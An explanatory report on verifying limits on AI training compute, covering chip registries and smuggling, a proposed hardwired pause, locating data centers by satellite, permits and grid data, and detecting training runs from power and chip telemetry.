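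About 2,900 H100s are enough to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025, so the run would need 0.02% of them. A registry would have to account for at least 99.98% of these chips to rule out such a run by counting alone.

Tracking chips will get harder as their number grows. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites a New York Times estimate that the world will have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as in 2026. That implies a current stock of about 20 million, doubling roughly every nine months. The estimate counts physical chips, and the last two columns below treat each one as an H100. Those columns are therefore approximate, since many new chips are faster.

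| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Share of 15 million (late 2025) | Share of 20 million (2026) | Share of 200 million (end of 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.002% | 0.0015% | 0.00015% |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.02% | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 0.2% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

Even ordinary wear could leave a gap this large. If owners scrapped 1% of 20 million chips in a year, they would remove 200,000 from the registry, more than enough for the largest run in the table. A state could report working chips as broken, so inspectors would have to see the broken chips or watch them being destroyed.

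On the other hand, missing chips are useful for a large run only if one party can assemble enough of them. A registry could miss 100,000 chips without much danger if they were spread across thousands of university departments. The authority mainly has to show that no single party has a large unregistered stock. It also has to consider how long a party might be willing to let a run take, since about 800 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

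### Smuggled chips and chips already sold

Large groups of chips can disappear from the record through smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of GPUs, while others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

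Estimates of the scale of diversion depend heavily on the method. C4ADS, a US nonprofit, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million in GPUs moving along regional trade routes. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips. The $4.6 billion counts these purchases whether or not the chips reached China. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted every GPU in its deployments.

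A 2025 Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office as saying that reports had identified at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, but they have not yet proved the charges.

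The table below converts four of these amounts into H100s at $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues used.

| Finding | Value | H100s | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments that C4ADS traced | $13.4 million | about 450 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| One network at the senator's minimum | $100 million | about 3,300 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Three months of smuggling (Financial Times) | $1 billion | about 33,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
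| Purchases linked to Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | about 153,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The conversion is rough. Smugglers charge a premium and often sell whole servers, so the money may have bought fewer chips. At $60,000 each, the three-month total would buy about 17,000 H100s. Newer chips, however, deliver more computation per dollar. The amounts cover different periods and probably overlap, so they can't be added up to estimate all smuggling. There is also no evidence that one buyer held all the chips in any row. But a single network could apparently move enough chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

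Much of this evidence exists because of export controls. An exporter applying for a license must name the buyer, the chips and the destination, and investigations of suspected violations uncover invoices and shipping documents. The controls could supply much of the data for a registry of chips abroad. But they also give some buyers a reason to hide, because a Chinese company that could buy the chips openly would not need a shell company in Malaysia. Sales within the United States need no export license, so the controls don't produce the records of chips in the United States that China would want under a treaty.

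The Bureau of Industry and Security has few resources to investigate what it learns. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026 and sent to the House, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. This could help find smuggled chips, since the people who buy, relabel, transport and install them could report the smuggling.

Most chips outside any registry, though, are there because manufacturers sold them legally before anyone thought of tracking them centrally, not because they were smuggled. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, says that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000. But 10,000 H100s can perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so a site too small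 for intelligence services to find could still exceed the EU's threshold.

New, trackable chips would take years to replace the old ones. If the New York Times estimate is right, today's chips will make up only a tenth of the total by the end of 2028. But one in a thousand of today's chips would still be 20,000, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 15 days if they were H100s.

### A hardwired pause

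In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper with a more drastic proposal, which they call a hardwired pause. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models. Three of the researchers summarized the plan in an essay, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. Its main steps are:

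1. Factories switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Some versions would have the design and weights of one approved model built into the chip.
2. Governments find and register existing chips that can train, and verify that their owners are not using them for that.
3. Owners retire the old chips as inference-only chips replace them.
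4. Researchers who need training-capable chips use them for declared work at internationally governed sites.

Eichengreen and colleagues think such a pause could last a decade or more. Their plan assumes that the United States and China would both want it if each could verify that the other was complying.

Stopping production would not remove the need for detection. Governments would still have to find secret chip plants, diverted lithography machines and unregistered old chips. They would also have to check that chips sold as inference-only could not be used for training and that registered old chips, for as long as they lasted, were not secretly being used for it. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might fail without strict monitoring of factories and a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

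Their best argument is that a violation would have to be enormous. In an interview with Nautilus, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A model significantly beyond it would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Taking 100,000 as the minimum, an evader would need 0.5% of the current 20 million chips. A census could therefore miss almost 0.5% of all chips and still rule out a run on that scale, but it could miss only about 0.015% if it had to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Fithian also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

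This margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a task that initially needed 100,000 chips would need about 3,700 after three years, 410 after five and two after ten. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the length of the pause depends on this rate and that cheating could become easier to hide.

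Reinforcement learning raises another difficulty, because much of it consists of running the model to generate attempts at a task. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers a developer that does 95% of the work on monitored chips and uses hidden data centers only for the 5% that updates the parameters. A developer that needed 100,000 chips would then have to hide only 5,000. The example concerns limits on communication between servers, but it also applies to inference-only chips that can load new weights. Chips with one model's weights built in would largely prevent this evasion, since they could not run the updated model. Such chips normally become obsolete when a better model appears, but Eichengreen and colleagues expect this to matter less during a pause.

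Fithian is optimistic about finding the old chips. Because they are expensive, companies keep records when they manufacture, sell and depreciate them, and a business that hid its purchase from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. These records should help find chips owned by ordinary companies. They would be less useful against smugglers, who already falsify their documents, and hardly useful at all against a government that controls its own tax office. Foreign manufacturers' sales records would be better evidence against a government, at least for chips it had not made itself.

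Fithian says China could hardly build a complete supply chain of its own in secret while foreign intelligence services were looking for it. He says it can already build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from overseas. He thinks that if China refused to join and expanded openly, other countries could slow it down but would find it much harder to impose a pause. Holliday suggests that political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan.

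## Can a large AI data center be found and measured from outside?

Any census of AI chips would miss some, so someone would have to find the buildings that hold them. Sastry and colleagues expected this to be feasible because large AI sites need so much space, power and cooling. Their claim can now be tested because researchers without legal powers look for these sites and publish what they find. They are good at finding sites of 100 MW or more whose owners build openly. Sites below 10 MW are much harder to find, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 4 MW.

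### From a news report to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find a data center, study it and estimate its capacity. They usually start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news article, a social media post or someone else's database. They first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, for example. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it until they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

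From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. The analysts look for a combination of three signs:

- **Cooling units.** These are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. AI chips produce so much heat that the equipment rarely fits indoors.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel machines, which appear as a row of smaller boxes along the side of the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
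- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually a gray slab covered with electrical equipment. In China and some other countries, it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show when a builder clears land or finishes a roof. The analysts need commercial images in which a pixel covers 30 cm or less to count the fans on each cooling unit. They also search local permit databases. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. At many sites the generators could carry the full load, so their total capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power. This estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest sites, where backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power.

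The analysts then convert what they have seen into computing capacity. They first estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The model's inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it covers. Three formulas do the rest:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

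Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computers and their network. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

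The third formula requires a chip type, which satellite images don't show. If the company hasn't disclosed it, the analysts infer it from the owner's known purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, they would assume a mix of the two generations of chips that Google was installing at the time.

### A building in Texas and a building in Nebraska

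OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best documented. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building there. Some come from direct reports, others from the cooling equipment and the chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. Their default values allow a rough conversion of this figure into chips, if the building holds NVIDIA GB200s rated at 1,200 watts:

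1. Dividing 147 MW by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power.
2. Each chip needs 1,200 watts × 1.74, or about 2.09 kW, including its share of the server and network.
3. Dividing 105 MW by 2.09 kW gives about 50,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole campus has 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, one building has about 130,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were used for one job at 40% utilization, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 22 days.

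The estimate depends heavily on the chip type. An analyst who wrongly assumed the building held H100s, at 1.27 kW of IT power each, would infer about 82,000 chips and underestimate its computing capacity by more than a third.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows a different difficulty. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate. By the first formula, that much cooling implies at least 175 MW of IT power. But *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's database entry for the site, lists only 79 MW for each building. Google may have installed spare cooling capacity, but neither page explains the gap. The match with the permit is therefore better evidence that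 analysts can measure cooling capacity than that they can measure IT power.

### Accuracy and coverage

The estimates are generally accurate enough to be useful. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true value between 71 and 140 MW. For the Abilene building, the same factor would put the time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP between 16 and 31 days.

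This figure warrants caution for two reasons. The analysts tuned the cooling model to the same reference data they used to measure its errors, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs. They also have an exact cooling capacity for only two sites. For the others, they compare the model's results with other estimates, such as one based on the number of chips, and the results are between 77% and 118% of those estimates.

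The cooling model's estimates can be badly wrong if the analysts misidentify the equipment. They first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, more than any data center in the database has today, because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller one might have gone unnoticed. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

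Coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 the database included an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it included 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, so the database might be missing between about a fifth and 70% of the world's AI computing capacity.

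Some data centers are missing because the analysts have not studied them. The analysts work mainly from the largest sites downward and, with some exceptions, leave out data centers that opened before 2024. Coverage tripled in about a year, which suggests that many of the sites missing in 2025 had simply not been studied yet. More evidence is needed to show that the same methods can find the rest. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of AI computing, and that some are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them.

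Coverage is also weaker outside the United States, although the analysts accept smaller sites abroad to balance the database. Rules on publishing permits vary by country, and without permits it is hard to know what a builder plans next. Even in the United States, public records have errors. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial images at 3 cm resolution to check the locations of large data centers. It cautions that the images can be out of date, that an address may belong to another building on the same campus, and that new sites may not appear on any map.

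Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. A data center's capacity is therefore only an upper limit on the size of its largest cluster, which could be much smaller.

### Watching a site over time

Satellite images are particularly good for checking a builder's claims about its own progress. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on two sites in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The author had contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check on the database's methods, but anyone can look at the same images.

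The first site is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image taken the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, but its schedule also slipped. The company first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, and later said the initial phase would finish in December 2026.

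Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, revealed gas turbines that the company had no permit to install. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but the photographs showed 35 on the site by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It got approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Campaigners could legally fly over Memphis to take the aerial photographs, but a foreign government can't count on doing that over a rival's territory. Satellite images could have shown the turbines as well, though.

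Colossus also illustrates how precise power estimates are. The local utility had published the capacity of two of the three substations, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the larger of these, so an observer could estimate its capacity at roughly 150 MW too. The utility later confirmed the site's total as 300 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW.

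The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than for finding unknown data centers or following their operations. Construction changes a large area over many months, and almost two years for the largest sites, so an observer has many chances to photograph it. Images of the foundations may show where the rows of servers will stand. Once the building is finished, little changes outside except the cars in the parking lot. Finding an unknown site is difficult because the buildings can look generic, and nearby power equipment may belong to someone else.

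Satellite images sometimes show that a data center is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks operations at a site in Inner Mongolia building by building. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored traces in the image. The analysts used these traces, and in one case parked cars, to judge when three of the buildings had started operating. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above the cooling towers of the first building but none above those of another, where a crane was still standing, and concluded that the latter was not yet running at full capacity. By August they estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

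Horinger is encouraging because it shows that outsiders can measure a large data center in China, but the site was never secret. Construction began after an official ceremony, and the estimates also use company disclosures, a local government announcement and a reported figure for how full the server racks were.

Thermal images may eventually give better evidence of activity. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because computing equipment produces heat that is hard to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish objects about 3.5 meters across by their heat. The Federation of American Scientists expects this resolution to be enough to show useful features of a data center but leaves the testing to future research.

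In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, of what type, or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists considers this too conservative, since images can still support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support the Federation's view for power capacity, but Heim and Pilz's point about chips is still a good one. The estimates for Abilene correspond to about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and those for Horinger to about 480. An observer who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong kind of chip could be wrong about the computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

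### Electricity, permits and customs records

A data center missed in satellite images might still be found through its electricity use. Most buildings use much more power by day than by night, while a data center's use is high and nearly constant. An electricity company, or a government with access to its records, could search for customers with this pattern.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock, like AI data centers. So do cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. A steady load of 10 MW is therefore a reason to investigate a building, but it doesn't show what is inside.

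The smaller the load, the more sites there are to check. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both figures cover only known data centers. A load of 0.1 MW is also typical of mid-size businesses, of which there are millions.

Access to electricity data is another problem. In the United States, outsiders can learn a good deal without seeing electricity bills, because utilities announce large new connections, as the one in Memphis did for xAI, and the grid operator MISO has published lists of expected new loads, many of them data centers. But a foreign government that wants to monitor a rival's grid would need the rival's consent or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, espionage. Monitoring the grid would also miss power generated off it, although generating equipment can be conspicuous,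 as the turbines in Memphis were.

Electricity data can also help estimate how much work a site has done. Economists have similarly compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to judge whether officials exaggerated it. By the conversion used for H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 41 MW for 100 days, or about 98 GWh. But the same energy would support 2.6 times as much computation at Abilene as at Horinger, if overheads were similar. Capacity is also a poor guide to consumption, because the average data center in the database uses only 60% to 80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI. A meter reading would show how much energy a site used, but not how much computation it got from each unit of energy.

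Customs records can reveal chips before anyone knows where the data center is. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what the declared data centers in a region need. This could show a government that some chips were unaccounted for, but it would then have to search the region by other means. The method also works only for imported chips, so import records for NVIDIA hardware would not reveal a site like Horinger, which uses Huawei chips.

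Sales records can connect many chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data, which links 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of the others are in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million H100-equivalents is about the capacity of the entire Abilene site. There is no evidence that any one party holds that many untraced chips. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

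### Runs at the legal thresholds

The visible sites are much larger than a training run at the legal thresholds would require. Epoch AI's database listed 99 data centers at the end of November 2026, with a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW, or an average of 206 MW each. In 100 days, H100s using about that much power could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times the one in the American state laws.

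The largest site in the database is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares it with training runs of different sizes, assuming 40% utilization throughout. The third column describes a site built for each run alone.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Load over 100 days on H100s | How a dedicated site would look | Share of Colossus 2 for 100 days | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
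|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.4 MW | Cooling like that of an ordinary commercial building | 0.02% | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 4 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or large office | 0.2% | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 41 MW | Large, recognizable cooling equipment | 2% | 2 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 205 MW | Typical of the sites in public surveys | 10% | 10 days |

The descriptions in the third column are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, which usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small is conspicuous, because only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would more likely use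 air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hotels, hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container and is cooled by the kind of unit found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

A company could carry out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a building that no public survey would include, even without trying to hide it, or on a fraction of a well-known site. If the estimate of Colossus 2's IT power is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be between 890 and 1,744 MW. The load of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is about 0.5% of the width of that range, and that of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is about 5%. An observer who has found and measured the site still has to learn what its chips are computing.

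A site built specially for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is easier to detect, but how much easier depends on its hardware. 29,000 H100-equivalents need about 23 MW of IT power at Abilene's ratio of computing to power, and about 61 MW at Horinger's. A country that relies on less efficient chips therefore has to build larger sites for the same run, which its rivals can see more easily.

These gaps are widening. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity every seven months. At that rate, the share of the largest site's capacity needed for a training run at a fixed compute threshold will halve every seven months. This matters less to a regulator who only wants to know which companies can train the most advanced models, because those companies need very large sites.

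### When the owner wants to hide

Most of this evidence concerns owners who made little effort to hide their data centers. They issued press releases, applied for permits and, in Elon Musk's case, posted about their chips on social media. Epoch AI's success in finding these sites is very weak evidence that it could find one built by a government that did none of this.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 MW that nobody is hiding. They rely mainly on one open-source project that trained a computer program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that a single study isn't enough to establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

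That result seems to conflict with the Federation of American Scientists' view that finding even very large data centers from scratch may not be feasible. False alarms may be part of the explanation. Suppose a search covers 1 million large buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers. If the program recognizes all 1,000 but also mistakes 1% of the other buildings for data centers, it will produce almost 10,000 false alarms, or about ten for each real site. An intelligence agency could check the roughly 11,000 flagged buildings more closely, but a small research group would not have the resources and would do better to start with a news report.

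Published estimates of whether a deliberately hidden data center would be found usually give a size or a share of chips instead of a probability. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They describe this range as very uncertain. The *If Anyone Builds It* website gave a somewhat more hopeful estimate, that intelligence services would find sites as small as 10,000. Neither estimate comes from a test in which one team hid a data center and another looked for it.

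The most optimistic figures come from discussions of Plan A, a proposed agreement for the United States and China to control AI development together. Its designers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. They expect most chips to be in giant data centers and think the governments could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarize the plan, report that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that owners could declare.

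Even 1.5% of 20 million chips is 300,000. A government that controlled that many H100s could carry out ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time and finish them in 100 days. The 98.5% also depends on both governments opening their companies' records and letting each other take part in the audits, so it isn't an estimate of what one country could find by watching another. The 99% describes where the chips are, so it is little help in predicting where they would be if a government decided to move some of them.

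Plan A requires less than finding every chip. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it claims that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects conducted in the open. If that is right, the two governments could tolerate some hidden capacity as long as it stayed small compared with the declared total. A treaty that bans every run above a fixed threshold does not allow this tolerance.

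Nobody can measure the success rate for finding hidden sites the way Epoch AI measures its errors on known ones, because a site that stays hidden never enters the sample. Using several methods should improve the odds of finding a site. But like Baker and colleagues' layers of verification, the methods are less independent than they look, because a government that takes care to defeat one will probably take care to defeat the others.

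The hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out could perform up to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than any of the legal thresholds. A government that searched a rival's territory and found nothing could be fairly confident that the rival had no hidden site with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, but the rival could still have carried out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

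## Can an observer tell what a known data center is computing?

An observer who has found a data center and measured its capacity still doesn't know whether its chips are training a model, running one (inference) or doing something else. Researchers use the term "workload classification" for working this out from measurements. How well it works depends mainly on how close the observer can get. A satellite can show roughly whether a site is busy. A fast meter on the site's power supply could probably reveal a large training run, and instruments attached to single chips have distinguished ordinary training from inference with about 97% accuracy. But the 2026 experiments used either simulations or at most eight chips at a time, and focused on conventional training rather than reinforcement learning.

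### Heat and power from outside the fence

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a thermal image gives an observer about as much information as a rough power reading. Training a model and answering customers' questions produce the same kind of heat. Cooling water and the building smooth out changes that last only seconds, and a satellite can observe a site only briefly on each pass. A series of images might show that a site had started up or gone idle for weeks, but probably not what it was computing. The images also would not show whose work the chips were doing, because an owner may rent them out.

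The electricity supply is more revealing, because a site's power draw repeatedly rises and falls during training. In each step of a run, thousands of chips draw high power while they compute together, then low power while they pause to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds during these pauses. Across a whole site, the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026). Inference usually has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the servers handle a constantly changing mix of them.

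The pulse can spread to the public grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) says utilities have begun to flag the fast swings as a reliability problem. A grid operator might therefore notice a very large training run without entering the site.

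Power swings may not remain useful evidence. They can damage generators and destabilize the grid, and according to *EasyRider*, authorities have refused some new data centers for this reason. Builders therefore have a strong incentive to smooth the load, even if they have nothing to hide. The *EasyRider* prototype spreads a sudden drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes another power supply for the same purpose. As more data centers install this equipment, an observer on the public grid will see less, and an inspector will need a meter closer to the chips.

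### A meter on the site's power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for a meter that an inspector could clamp onto a site's power cables. The inspector would not have to trust the operator's hardware or staff. The method looks for the rhythm of training, which drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. It works in three steps:

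1. The software cuts a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in a band around one cycle per second.
2. It looks for a strong rhythm that continues from frame to frame, allowing the frequency to drift but penalizing large jumps. Researchers already use this technique in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.
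3. It raises an alarm if the rhythm's score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

The detector caught at least 96% of simulated training runs that operators did not try to hide. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted substantially. The meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an ordinary billing meter is far too slow.

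A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at a site without a large training run, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many periods, which lowers the rate to about 0.1% for a whole day. If inspectors ran a new test each day at all 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database, they could expect about 36 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate one by one.

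An operator can also alter a training run so that its measurements look more like those of other work, though this usually makes the run slower or less efficient. Against the most effective disguise they tried, Kimpson and colleagues missed up to 73% of five-minute periods but detected 87% of the simulated runs within a day. Watching for longer would hardly have helped with the rest, because the evidence did not build up over time for 25 of the 200 runs.

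In an experiment with a very small language model, that disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed the same proportion of extra computation, the developer would need about 56,000 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000, and so would have more chips and a larger building to hide. Nobody knows whether the increase is as high for large models.

No one has yet tested the detector on a real data center. Facility-scale power data are mostly proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues generated their own. They took the power pattern for training from Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements. They constructed the pattern for inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They plan a study with real hardware.

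Even a perfect version would detect only a regular rhythm. Some scientific computing has a similar rhythm, and inference in large batches may too. Inspectors also couldn't learn a run's size from the meter, so they couldn't tell whether the rules forbid it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 100 days would take up only 2% of Colossus 2, while the smallest share Kimpson and colleagues simulated was 20%. At the largest sites, a single meter might therefore miss a run that the law covers, and inspectors would probably need meters on separate parts of the building.

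### Instruments at the chip

An inspector close to the chips can also look for a step that occurs in training but not in inference, when the chip updates the model's parameters. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They found that the chip draws recognizably less power during the update than during the rest of training, because the update spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory. They recorded 17 open language models during training and inference, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI workloads.

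In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to detect AI training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips provide without slowing down, including power, temperature and memory use. These readings reveal nothing directly about the model or its data. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in new ways, measured how often the classifier failed, and retrained it on the failures. They also left each type of disguise out of the classifier's training data in turn, to test how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

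| | Chip's own readings | External current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at a time | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, read once a second | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds each |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy over all runs | 97% accuracy on ordinary work |
| Unfamiliar disguises | 92% accuracy on average; 43–87% on the hardest | At least 99% detection for three of four; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
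| Who controls the measurement | The operator, unless the chip prevents tampering | The inspector |

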